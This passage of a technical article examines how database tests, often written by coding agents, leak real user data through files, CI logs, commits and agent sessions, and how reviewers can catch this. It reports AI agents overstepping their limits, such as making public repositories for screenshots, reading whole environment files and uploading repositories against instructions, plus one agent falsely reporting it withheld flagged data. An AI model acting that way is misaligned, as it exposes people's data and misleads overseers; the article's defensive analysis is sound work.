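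Security teams often classify leaks using a standard scheme such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Its exfiltration tactic covers attempts to steal data, including by sending it to a code repository, cloud storage or a webhook (a web address that accepts automated messages). Gathering the data in a local file beforehand is staging, which belongs to a separate tactic, collection. Under this scheme, a thief's report file is staged data until something moves it off the machine.

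Unlike ATT&CK, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software flaws that MITRE also maintains, applies even when there is no adversary. Its entry CWE-532 covers software that writes sensitive information to a log file. A team that finds patients' names in a CI log can therefore file the problem under CWE-532 immediately and add an ATT&CK label only if it finds evidence of theft.

### Files that the test writes

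Anyone who can open the folder containing a report file can read the file. On a developer's laptop, the file stays until somebody deletes it, and backup software may have copied it by then. On GitHub-hosted CI machines, the file disappears with the machine when the job ends, unless another step saves it.

A test output file containing user records looks normal because testing tools write files all the time. For example, pytest can write its results to an XML file for CI services to read, and a test can add its own values to that file. A test might reasonably add a row count, but it can also add a patient's name in the same way.

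The evidence is the file itself and the line of code that writes it. Most laptops don't record who has opened a file, so a team that finds the file usually can't prove that nobody read it.

### Snapshots and fixtures in the repository

A snapshot test saves the output of some code and compares later output with the saved copy. Developers commit the snapshot to the repository because the test needs it on every machine. If the first run used the live database, the snapshot contains real user records, such as appointments. Real records also end up in the repository when somebody fills a fixture file by exporting a few rows from that database.

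Good test data is supposed to look real, so a reviewer often can't tell an invented patient from a real one by reading the file. Everyone who can read the repository can read any real patient records in that file.

Committed data is also the hardest to remove, because Git, the tool that tracks changes to the code, keeps old versions of every file. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an experiment in which GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an AI agent access to it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the next commit had removed. The agent used ordinary Git commands, and it looked for credentials even when the prompt only asked it to assess the repository's security. The experiment didn't include personal records, but Git stores those in the same way.

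The history that preserves the leak is also good evidence of it. A commit records an author, a date and the exact contents.

Coding agents have already committed sensitive files on a large scale. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. Only 1,122 of them, about 1%, held a real secret, but the secrets included 379 database passwords. One was the owner-role password for the cloud database of a medical-records app. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials still worked.

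Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file, but according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, that setting is stored only on the developer's machine, so a copy of the project on another machine has no protection. Claude co-authored the commit that caused the exposure in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. A report file full of appointments could reach a repository in the same way if the project doesn't include an instruction for Git to ignore the output folder.

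The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites a GitGuardian finding that AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at twice the human rate in 2025. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't explain whether the two groups of commits were comparable.

### Failure messages

On a developer's machine, pytest by default limits what a failing test prints to 8 lines or 640 characters, whichever comes first. One appointment, with a name, a phone number and a reason for the visit, fits easily into 640 characters. The -vv option removes the limit.

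Another option, --showlocals, adds the values of the test's variables to the failure message. Suppose a clinic test loads all the appointments it can access into a variable, counts them and asserts that the count is zero. The assertion checks only a number, but with --showlocals a failure can also print appointments. Counting the rows inside the database avoids this, because the test then never loads the appointments.

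Developers also print data on purpose while debugging, and may forget to remove the line. pytest's *How to capture stdout/stderr output* explains that pytest captures printed text and normally shows it only when a test or its set-up fails. A forgotten print line can therefore go unnoticed for months. The `-s` option turns capturing off, so the text appears on every run, even when the tests pass.

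Failure messages look normal because developers need the details to fix the fault. On a laptop, only the developer and any coding agent that ran the test see the messages, and little evidence remains once the terminal window closes. In CI, the messages go into the log.

### CI logs and stored artifacts

A CI service can also store artifacts, which are files that a run saves for later download. If a project's CI configuration saves the whole output folder as an artifact, the report file from the leaking clinic test leaves the machine even though the test never sends it anywhere.

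On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, anyone who can read a repository can read its logs and download its artifacts. This usually means colleagues and GitHub itself for a private repository, and anybody with a GitHub account for a public one. GitHub replaces a team's stored secrets with asterisks in logs, but a patient's name isn't a stored secret, so it appears in full.

GitHub keeps logs and artifacts for 90 days by default, according to its *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses*. A team can set this period to between 1 and 90 days for a public repository, or between 1 and 400 days for a private one. A new setting applies only to later runs, so shortening the period after a leak doesn't remove the log that contains the leaked data.

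Until 1 October 2026, GitHub kept checks, the results that appear beside a pull request, for more than 400 days, whatever retention period the team had chosen. Some testing tools copy failure messages into checks, so a patient's details could remain there for most of a year after the log was deleted.

In March 2025, an attacker used CI logs to expose secrets from many projects at once. The attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Actions add-on that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files in a change, and moved its existing version labels to the altered code. Projects then started running that code without changing anything themselves. The altered code searched the CI machine's memory for secrets and printed them to the log. StepSecurity, the security firm that detected the compromise, warned that anyone could read the secrets in public repositories' logs. Because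 GitHub published those logs, the attacker didn't need a server to receive the data.

The tj-actions attack was deliberate and took credentials rather than users' records. A test that prints appointments to a public repository's log exposes them to the same readers without an attacker.

CI logs look normal because every run produces one, and few people read the log of a run that passed. While a log exists, it is good evidence because it records the exact text along with a time and a commit, though it doesn't show who has read it.

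### Error-tracking services

An error-tracking service, such as Sentry, collects crash reports. A report usually contains the error message and the line of code, and it may include the values of variables or the request that caused the crash. Team members with an account and the provider can read it. How long it lasts depends on the team's plan and settings.

An isolation check often starts the application itself. If the application starts with its live settings, it may send its errors to the live error-tracking account, and an error in the code that handles an appointment could include the patient's details. A failed assertion doesn't normally reach that account, because the testing tool catches it first.

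The test file may contain nothing about error tracking, so a reviewer has to look at the application's settings. The crash report records the time of the error and often the name of the environment. If that name is "production", the team may mistake the report for a customer's problem and never connect it with a test.

### Network requests

A test can also send data straight to another computer, for instance by uploading a file to cloud storage or posting a message in a chat channel. Doing this to steal data fits ATT&CK's exfiltration tactic more directly than the other routes do.

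Tests have ordinary reasons to use the network, such as calling the application or sending results to a dashboard. A reviewer who sees a network address in the code or in a setting needs to know who controls it and what the test sends there. The data could reach colleagues in a chat channel, a service provider or a stranger, and whoever receives it decides how long to keep it.

The company's network logs may show when the connection took place and how much data it carried, but they seldom show the contents. A team that runs its tests on a CI provider's machines may not have these logs.

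### The coding agent's conversation

The model behind a coding agent usually runs on its provider's computers. When the agent runs a query or a test, it sends the result to the model as text so the model can choose the next step. If the result includes real appointments, the provider receives them, even if the test writes no file and prints nothing in CI. The contract and the account settings determine how long the provider keeps them.

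It looks normal for an agent to examine a few rows before it writes a test, since a careful developer might do the same. But many tools save a record of the session on the developer's machine, which creates another copy of the data. According to Cybernews, Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts and agents' memory files that developers had committed to GitHub.

Agents sometimes read far more than they need. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files and, according to its own output, leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The account comes from NordLayer, a network security vendor, but the mechanism is simple.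 If an agent opens a whole file to find one setting, everything in the file enters the conversation. Likewise, if it selects every column of the appointments table to find the name of one, patients' records enter the conversation.

The coding tool that calls the model can also send data. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), another entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that xAI's coding tool uploaded whole repositories and their histories to cloud storage without users' consent, even when users had told it not to open certain files. xAI then disabled the feature. Those uploads would have included any real appointments in a committed fixture.

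### From the conversation to a pull request

An agent often writes the pull request description as well as the code, and may include test results as proof that its change works. Everyone who can view the pull request, not just the provider, can then read any user records in those results.

Glow Labs, a security research group, found a version of this problem and named it PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a change to a screen worked, and reviewers wanted to see screenshots. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the screenshots in public repositories instead. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations. One manufacturer's images showed a utility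 company's billing records.

In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team is unlikely to look. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test project. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* quotes the agent's explanation that it had created a public repository because images from a private one would appear broken to reviewers. The agent was right about the display problem but ignored the fact that private repositories restrict access to protect their contents.

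PixelLeak is the closest published case to an isolation check that leaks the data it presents as proof. Developers had asked agents to verify a change, and the evidence the agents offered contained real customers' data.

### How often agents disclose too much

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea have measured accidental disclosure under controlled conditions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 12 workplace and personal tasks with no attacker. One task required an agent to write public help pages from customer support records. Another required it to send a meeting summary to an outside company without revealing that the agent's employer was considering suing that company.

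Three unnamed models attempted each task ten times in each institute's own test system, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model judged the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some on correctness and others on safe data handling. People checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 99.3% of them in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every correctness and safety criterion, depending on the model, task set and test system. Most failures were partial, since each model met at least 80% of the safety criteria in each task set.

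One task is especially close to the problem of leaking tests. The agent had to copy CI configuration from a private repository to a public template and leave out the passwords, keys and server addresses. In Korea's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion, but none of the three was fully safe in more than 10% of its runs. A developer who checked only whether the new configuration was complete would have accepted most of the configurations that leaked.

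Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had disclosed. One recognised that a customer mustn't see the internal risk flags on their account, sent the customer those flags, and then reported that it hadn't revealed them. Baek and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent actually sent.

These percentages don't give a leak rate for isolation checks, because none of the tasks involved writing one, the data was fictional, and the results depended on the test system. On Singapore's tasks, the best model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system but only 35.0% in Korea's. The study is still better evidence than a collection of incidents, because it counts successful runs as well as failures.

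### The routes compared

The table assumes that a test, or the agent writing it, has read real appointments.

| Output route | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Why it looks normal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File written by the test | Anyone with access to the folder | Until someone deletes it, or until the job ends on GitHub's CI machines | Testing tools often write files | The file and the line that writes it |
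| Snapshot or fixture | Everyone who can read the repository | As long as the history or any copy of it exists | Test data should look real | A commit with author, date and contents |
| Failure message | The developer, an agent that runs the test, and readers of the CI log | Until the terminal closes, or as long as the log | Developers need details to fix faults | The text, if something saved it |
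| CI log or artifact | Colleagues and the CI provider; anyone with an account if the repository is public | 90 days by default on GitHub | Every run produces a log | Text or files tied to a run and a commit |
| Error-tracking service | Team members with an account, and the provider | Depends on the plan and settings | It resembles an ordinary crash | A report with a time and often an environment |
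| Network request | Whoever controls the address | The recipient decides | Tests often call other services | The address, and perhaps a network log |
| Agent's conversation | The provider, then anyone who can open the pull request | Depends on the contract; saved transcripts and pull requests may last longer | Agents examine data before writing code | The session record and the pull request |

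## Is there ever a good reason to test isolation on real data?

The simplest protection against all of these leaks is to keep real records out of tests. Some developers object that invented records are too tidy to test isolation properly. Neon, the PostgreSQL hosting company, makes a strong case for this objection in a guide to testing row-level security. The company also sells a product that gives tests a copy of the live database.

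### The rows nobody thinks to invent

Developers usually fill a test database with a seed script, a program that inserts the same invented records every time. Neon points out that these scripts fall out of step with the live system, so a pass may only mean that the test data is wrong. Seed scripts also lack the irregular records that a live system collects over the years. Neon lists four kinds:

- orphaned memberships, such as a record that links a user to an organisation that no longer exists
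- users whom the system has marked as deleted but who still hold API keys
- old rows with no organisation
- contractors with access to several tenants

Isolation could easily fail on records like these, because a developer writing an access rule tends to picture a user with one organisation and a row with one owner. However, Neon doesn't describe any incident where this happened or estimate how often it does.

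Most of the other problems in Neon's guide come from how the live system is set up, which a team can reproduce without the real records. The best example is the connection pool, a set of open database connections that an application reuses. Suppose the application sets "current clinic" to A on one of these connections while handling a request from clinic A. If that setting outlasts the request, and the next request on that connection comes from clinic B but doesn't set its own clinic, B's staff see A's appointments. Making the setting expire at the end of each transaction fixes this. Neon's test sends requests from two tenants at once and checks that neither sees the other's rows. Two invented clinics are enough for this test, as long as it uses the same kind of pool as the live system.

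Tests on invented data can also expose background jobs that connect under the wrong role. They can expose queries that become slow on a large table too, since a script can generate a million appointments. The main remaining reason to want real data is its irregular rows.

### A copy of production for every pull request

Neon's answer is a database branch, a separate copy of a database that a test can change without affecting the original. Branches are copy-on-write, so a new branch shares its parent's stored data and takes up extra space only when something changes. According to Neon, a branch is ready in a second or two whether the parent holds one gigabyte or one terabyte. Ordinary copying becomes too slow to repeat for every pull request once a database exceeds about 100 gigabytes.

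In the suggested workflow, the CI service creates a branch of the production database when a developer opens a pull request, runs the tests on it under the restricted role, and deletes it when the pull request closes. This is much safer than pointing a test at the live database, because the test can't damage anything customers use. But it doesn't protect confidentiality, since the branch contains the same patient data.

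Each copy also lets more people and programs read those patients' records. The CI service runs whatever test code the pull request contains, usually before anyone has reviewed it. A developer or coding agent with no access to the live database could therefore open a pull request whose code reads 40,000 real appointments. The restricted role limits each query to one clinic, but in Neon's first example the program that connects also chooses the tenant, so a test could go through the clinics one at a time.

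If the application keeps its users and login sessions in the database, the branch copies those too. Neon presents this as an advantage, because testers can then log in as they would on the live system. Deleting the branch doesn't remove any appointments that a test printed to the CI log.

Neon offers anonymised branches for teams that need to mask personal data. Its checklist specifies only a "production-shaped" parent, which could be a masked database, but the guide's commands create branches directly from production.

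### The appointment with no clinic

Suppose the booking system began with a single clinic, and its appointments table had no clinic column. When other clinics joined, a developer added the column and ran a script to fill it in for the existing appointments. To keep those appointments visible in the meantime, the developer wrote a row-level rule that shows a row if its clinic column matches the current clinic or is blank. The script missed one appointment, and nobody removed the exception for blanks. All 25 clinics can now see that patient's name and reason for visiting.

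The earlier test with six invented appointments doesn't find this fault. Acting as A, it counts three of A's appointments and none of B's, so it passes. It would also pass on a full copy of the live database, even though the copy contains the stray appointment, because that appointment doesn't belong to B and the test never checks for it.

A broader assertion would catch it. Acting as A, the test counts every appointment it can see and expects three. On the full copy it finds four. The developer has to write this count carefully, because a query for appointments whose clinic "is not A" leaves out the blank one: in SQL, the language of database queries, comparing a blank with anything is neither true nor false. (For the same reason, a rule without the exception would hide the stray appointment from every clinic. The patient's own clinic would lose sight of it, but nobody else would see it.)

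Neon's sample test gets this right. It logs in as a member of one organisation, collects the organisation identifier from every row returned, and requires that organisation's identifier to be the only one found. A blank identifier would make the test fail, and the failure message need only show identifiers.

Once the team knows about the stray appointment, it no longer needs the copy. A developer adds a seventh invented appointment, with no clinic, to the test database and runs the broader count as A. The test finds four appointments and fails. When the developer removes the exception from the rule, the test finds three and passes. The team can then assign the real appointment to its clinic and make the database reject blanks in that column. The database will then reject the seventh appointment, and the test can check that it does instead of counting appointments.

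The team can also learn about the stray appointment without copying anything. Somebody who already has access to the live database can count the appointments that have no clinic, and will find one. Similar counts would find the other irregularities on Neon's list, such as memberships that point to a missing organisation or users who belong to more than one. But this method only finds irregularities that somebody thinks to count.

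### Four kinds of test data compared

A team has four main options. A masked copy contains the real records, but a program has replaced or removed the identifying fields. The table's entries apply if the test uses the broader count.

| Test data | What it can find | Does it reveal the blank clinic? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Faults that affect ordinary rows, and set-up faults such as a badly configured pool | Only if a developer happens to think of blanks | Nobody's records |
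| Synthetic data modelled on known irregular cases | The same, and faults that involve any irregularity the team knows about | Yes, once somebody has counted the blanks | Nobody's records, if the developer invents the values instead of copying the row |
| Masked copy | Also faults that involve unknown irregularities, unless masking has tidied them away | Yes, if masking leaves the blank alone | Whatever the masking leaves, which may identify patients |
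| Full copy | Also faults that depend on the contents of masked fields | Yes | All 40,000 appointments, to everyone and every program that can reach the copy |

The full copy has a small advantage over the masked one, which matters when an access rule depends on a field that masking changes. For example, a rule might recognise contractors by their email domain, and a masking program might give every user the same domain. But most rules about tenants depend on identifiers, which masking can leave alone or replace consistently.

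An isolation check could use much less real data. The clinics' rule reads only the clinic identifier, so the team could copy that column and fill the others with invented values. The copy would keep all 40,000 rows, including the one with the blank, and would reveal little more than how many appointments each clinic has. This seems to be the best reply to Neon's argument, because it keeps the irregularities that matter to the rule and leaves out the patients' data. If the rule also depends on users and memberships, the copy needs those links too, with made-up numbers in place of the real identifiers.

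A good reason to use data derived from real records is to look for irregularities that nobody has thought of. That justifies only an occasional search, whose findings then go into the synthetic data, and doesn't justify running every pull request's tests against the whole table.

### How masked data can still identify people

Removing names and phone numbers often isn't enough to hide who a record is about, because the remaining fields can identify the person in combination. Suppose a masked appointment still shows the clinic, the date and time, and the reason for the visit. A developer who remembers that a colleague left early for the clinic down the road on 4 March can look for appointments there that afternoon. If there is only one, the developer learns why the colleague went.

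Masking can also link records together. Tests often need to know which appointments belong to the same patient, so a masking program may replace a patient's identifier with the same made-up number everywhere it appears. Anyone who recognises one of the patient's appointments can then find all the others.

Free-text fields can also contain names. A patient may write "follow-up for my son Daniel" as the reason for the visit, and a program that clears only the name column leaves the son's name in place.

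Some replacements are also reversible. A program might replace phone numbers with hashes, scrambled values that a formula calculates from the originals. The formula can't run backwards, but if it doesn't use a secret key, a computer can hash every possible ten-digit phone number, at most ten billion, and see which hashes match the stored ones.

Stronger masking reduces these risks by removing more detail, which an isolation check doesn't need. Listing the columns that the program may copy is safer than listing the columns it must hide. With a list of columns to hide, a new column for insurance numbers would appear unmasked in every copy until someone added it to the list.

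### Two European cases about test data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't ban tests on real people's data, but three of its principles limit them. Purpose limitation prohibits an organisation from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation lets the organisation keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

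The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied two of these principles to a test database in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about 248,000 euros, for breaching purpose limitation and storage limitation.

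The CJEU held that purpose limitation allows such a database if its purpose is compatible with the original one. Digi had collected the data to provide subscriptions, and errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service, so the court saw a specific link between the two purposes. But storage limitation forbids keeping the copy longer than the tests and corrections require. Digi argued that it had left the database in place through an oversight, but the court considered this irrelevant.

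*GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by Bálint Halász, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the Hungarian court annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage limitation. The authority then reduced the fine to 80 million forints. Digi had been entitled to make the copy, but it still had to pay most of the original fine because it kept the copy too long and secured it poorly.

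Testing whether clinics can see each other's appointments is also closely linked to running the booking system, so it might count as a compatible purpose. The clinics' position is weaker than Digi's in one respect, because the reason for a clinic visit is health data, a special category under the GDPR, whereas the CJEU noted that nothing before it suggested Digi's data was sensitive.

The CJEU also did not have to decide whether Digi could have run its tests without real data. The Norwegian data protection authority asked that question about the Norwegian Confederation of Sport. According to the authority's press release, republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, *Norwegian DPA*, 2021), the confederation was testing ways to move a database to the cloud. An error left personal data about 3.2 million people, including 486,447 children, on a public internet address for 87 days.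 The data included names, birth dates, addresses and club memberships.

The authority found that the confederation had no legal basis for testing with this data. Synthetic data, or at least far less personal data, would have been enough. The authority also found a breach of data minimisation and fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner, about 125,000 euros. Its director recommended using fictitious people, or "so-called Donald Duck data". As far as the authority knew, nobody had exploited the exposed data.

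The two decisions are consistent because they address different questions. The CJEU stressed that the GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, so an organisation with a compatible purpose must still use no more data than it needs. This makes real data hard to justify for an ordinary isolation check, which a team can run with a few invented appointments. A team searching for unknown irregularities has a stronger case for using data from the live system, but it would still have to explain why a copy without names or reasons for visits wouldn't be enough.

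### What the security standards allow

None of the main security standards forbids real data in tests outright. PCI DSS, the standard for payment cards, comes closest. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5* gives the current wording, which bars live card numbers (PANs) from pre-production environments unless the environment is inside the company's protected zone for cardholder data and meets every other requirement of the standard. The previous version had no such exception, as the title of Cloudaware's *6.4.3 Production data (live PANs) are not used for testing or development* shows.

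An old card number isn't necessarily safe to use. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5* points out that banks often reissue an expired card's number with a new expiry date. A company has to confirm that a number can't be used for payment or fraud before treating it as harmless.

Other standards permit real data in testing under certain conditions. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires organisations to approve, document and control the use of live data in test environments, and to protect those environments to the level the data requires (control SA-3(2)). Control PM-25 also requires organisations to minimise personal data in testing and use placeholder data where possible. Australia's government security manual, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1420*, allows production data in a test environment only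 if that environment is as secure as production.

A control from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also requires authorisation from the data's owners before anyone copies production data into another environment (quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Limitation of Production Data Use*). For the booking system, that would probably mean asking the clinics.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is the least specific. AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.33* gives control 8.33 as a single sentence: "Test information shall be appropriately selected, protected and managed." According to High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information*, the control is partly meant to protect operational information used for testing, which implies that some organisations will test with real data. ISMS.online's *ISO 27002 Control 8.33* reports that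 the accompanying guidance calls for safeguards such as masking or removal when the data is sensitive. AuditFront, which offers help with compliance, warns that an auditor who finds unmasked personal data in a test environment will object immediately. That may be true in practice, but it goes further than the control's wording.

The requirement to protect a copy as strictly as the original would be hard to meet with Neon's workflow. The clinics' software company would have to restrict who can run code on each branch and who can read the resulting logs, as it does for the live database. A developer who may not read patients' appointments in production shouldn't be able to read them on a branch through an unreviewed pull request.

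## What should a reviewer look for, and how closely are tests reviewed?

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request titled "Add tenant isolation test" for the clinic booking system. The pull request contains the leaking test, which is about 30 lines long, and small changes to a few other files. According to the description, all tests pass.

If CI has already run those tests, a copy of the appointments may exist before the review starts. A reviewer who finds a leak should therefore also check that run's log and artifacts. Rejecting the pull request still matters because a merged test runs again whenever somebody changes the code.

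The reviewer can compare the test with an honest one on the same five points as before, starting with the source of the data.

### Which database does the test connect to?

The clinic test gets its database connection from a shared helper, so the reviewer has to trace it to the configuration file or environment variable that supplies the address and, if the tests run in CI, to the secret that sets the variable. A name such as PROD_DATABASE_URL is an obvious sign that the test reads production data. Another sign is that the test counts appointments but never creates any.

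Missing set-up code often has a harmless explanation, because many projects fill the test database with a seed script before the first test starts. The author should be able to point to that script and name the server and database that the test used. The reviewer can also run the test on an empty, disposable database. A sound test will create its own appointments or fail because there are none, while the test that leaks data will pass and write an empty report.

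The machine used for this trial must not hold live credentials, because a reviewer who runs the test on a laptop that can reach the live system may make a second copy of the appointments.

### Under which role does it run?

A user name such as "postgres" or "owner" in the connection string suggests a role that row-level security doesn't restrict. A test run under such a role can't check the rule that separates the clinics, whatever it asserts.

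Legitimate tests also use powerful roles, often because that makes it easier to insert both clinics' appointments. The reviewer needs to know which role is active when the test runs the queries whose results it checks. A legitimate test has switched to the restricted role by then, while the leaking test uses the owner role throughout. An author can confirm the switch by asserting, just before those queries, that the current role is the restricted one.

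### Which rows and columns does it read?

The leaking test selects every column of every appointment. In SQL that is `SELECT *` with no condition on the clinic. In Rails, `Appointment.all` does the same and is short enough to overlook.

Many developers write such queries out of habit, and they do no harm when the data is six invented appointments. A test may also need a whole row, for instance to confirm that A's attempted change left B's appointment as it was. The reviewer can check whether an assertion uses each column. In the leaking test, only the line that writes the report uses the patients' names and reasons for visiting.

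### Can the assertion fail?

The clinic test asserts that the row count is zero or more, which is easy to recognise as a check that can never fail. Other cases are harder to spot. An assertion inside a loop over the rows never runs if the query returns none, and a test that catches every error may pass even if its query fails.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, suggest using pull request templates to ask reviewers whether the tests would fail under realistic faults. For the clinics, the realistic fault is a missing row-level rule. A developer can simulate this by switching the rule off in a test database.

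Checking that a test contains an assertion isn't enough, because a test can have one and still leak data, as the clinic test does. Milanese and colleagues found that tests added in pull requests were more likely to have an oracle, the part that decides whether a test passes, if an agent was involved (the odds were 1.71 times higher).

An assertion that always holds may be a placeholder, or the author may only have wanted to show that the query runs without an error. The test would be weak in either case, but neither purpose requires saving the rows.

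### Where does the output go?

The reviewer should find every line that writes a file, prints something or makes a network request, and check what data it outputs and who uses the result. The leaking test writes entire appointment records to a file in the reports folder.

A dashboard may read that folder, or a developer may have added the line while debugging and forgotten to remove it. If nothing in the project reads the file, the author can safely delete the line. If a dashboard reads the file, a row count should be enough.

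None of these signs proves a leak, since the appointments may be invented. But if the test saves whole rows and the author can't show where the data comes from, the reviewer should hold off on merging the pull request.

### Changes outside the test file

A pull request can also make tests leak user data without changing any test. This is hard to see because code review tools focus on the changed lines, a complaint developers made in *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018). One developer often had to search other code to find where a test's variable got its value. When a reviewer is checking whether a test is isolated from production, that variable may be the database connection.

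A change to a shared fixture probably has the widest effect. If 200 tests get their database connection from one helper, a one-line edit to that helper connects all of them to a different database, and none of their files is listed as changed. An edit to the test section of the configuration file can do the same. Either edit may be harmless if the test database has moved to a new server, which the person who runs the servers can confirm.

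In CI workflow files, the reviewer should look for new secrets passed to the test job, artifact steps that save more folders than before, and options that lengthen failure messages. A test job may well need a database password, but it should give access only to a disposable database.

A new dependency is a package of other people's code that usually runs with the same access as the test that loads it. It can read the connection string and any rows the test has fetched. Some testing add-ons exist to send results to an outside service, and pytest normally loads an installed add-on even if it isn't named in the tests. The reviewer should find out who publishes the package, what it sends, and whether the project specifies an exact version.

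Reviewers should also open new snapshots and fixture files, although review tools often hide large files until someone clicks on them. If a file contains people's names, the author should explain how they produced it.

### A short checklist

1. Where does the test's data come from, and which server and database did the last run use?
2. Which role is active when the test runs the queries behind its assertions?
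3. Does an assertion use every column that the test reads?
4. Does the test fail if somebody switches off the rule in a test database?
5. What does the test output besides a pass, a fail or a count, and who reads it?
6. Does the pull request change a connection, a secret, a saved folder, a shared fixture or a dependency?
7. Does it add data files, and how did the author make them?

A security checklist may add little once reviewers have been told to focus on security. *Less is More* (2022), an experiment on code review, found that this instruction helped developers find vulnerabilities, but that adding a checklist brought no further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change. Some older studies found that reviewers with a checklist caught more problems than reviewers without any method.

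One sentence in the pull request template, such as "Check where test data comes from and where it goes", might therefore provide most of the list's benefit. The list could still help a reviewer who doesn't know that the database address is outside the test file.

### How closely reviewers read tests before coding agents

Review guidance helps only if someone opens the test file. In a 2018 study, Spadini and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. When a change included both application code and tests, reviewers commented on 43% of the application files but 29% of the test files.

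Test files were about two-thirds as likely as application files to receive a review comment. The study describes them as almost two times less likely to be discussed, but that figure comes from a ratio of odds (1.90), not of probabilities. Tests didn't deserve less attention, since a separate analysis found no link between whether a file was a test and whether it later had defects. When a change contained only tests, reviewers commented on 48% of the files, slightly more than the 44% for changes with only application code. Reviewers seem willing to discuss tests when they don't also have application code to review.

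The researchers also interviewed 12 developers, and several said they sometimes don't look at the test files because it is enough to see that the files exist. One added that reviewers may trust the author too much. Another expected a call from the manager about a bug in the live product, but not about a bug in a test. This attitude makes sense only if a bad test causes trouble just for developers, which isn't true of a test that reads patients' appointments.

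Reading order also matters. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 92 developers to review small changes that contained planted bugs, and randomly assigned them to see either the tests or the application code first. Those who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for the other group. The two groups found similar shares of the application's bugs and took about the same time. But the tests-first group found only 8% of the maintainability problems in the application code, such as misleading names, compared with 21% for the other group. That trade-off seems acceptable for a pull request that changes database tests.

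These percentages aren't detection rates for everyday reviews, because the participants knew they were looking for defects and the researchers had planted more of them than a normal change would contain.

Of the 103 developers who answered the researchers' survey, only 18% always or almost always started a review with the tests. Among those who didn't start there, 35% said they followed the order in which their review tool listed the files. If the tool listed database tests first, more developers might start with them without needing to form a new habit.

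### What changed on GitHub

Sun and colleagues repeated the 2018 analysis on GitHub, using 68,892 pull requests from six large projects. In pull requests with both application and test files, reviewers commented on 36% of the application files and 27% of the test files, which reduces the odds ratio from 1.90 to 1.54. Both percentages are lower than in 2018, so the gap narrowed because reviewers commented on a smaller share of application files, not because they commented on more of the tests.

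The comments on tests were also more superficial. Of 770 sampled comments, 55% suggested improvements to tests that already worked, compared with 35% in the earlier study. Another 5.5% were about defects, compared with 9%, and 20% sought to understand the code, compared with 32%. For leaks, the drop in questions is probably more worrying than the drop in defect comments, because a reviewer is likely to find a leak by asking where the rows come from. The two studies cover different projects, though, so the platform may not explain the whole difference.

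The projects also varied widely. In VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, only 236 of 24,796 review comments were on test files.

Automation may have further reduced the attention reviewers give to tests. Reviewers of Pandas and Spark commented on tests less often after those projects adopted GitHub Actions. Across all six projects, the shift towards application code wasn't statistically significant, but it was when the researchers excluded VSCode. If reviewers rely on a passing run instead of reading the test, they will miss the leaking clinic test, which passes every time.

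The sampled comments date from about 2018 to 2024, so few of them can concern tests by today's coding agents.

### Who reviews the agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10% only by people.

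These figures partly reflect which projects use agents. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 71% of the agents' pull requests were reviewed, compared with 65% of the people's. The study's counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

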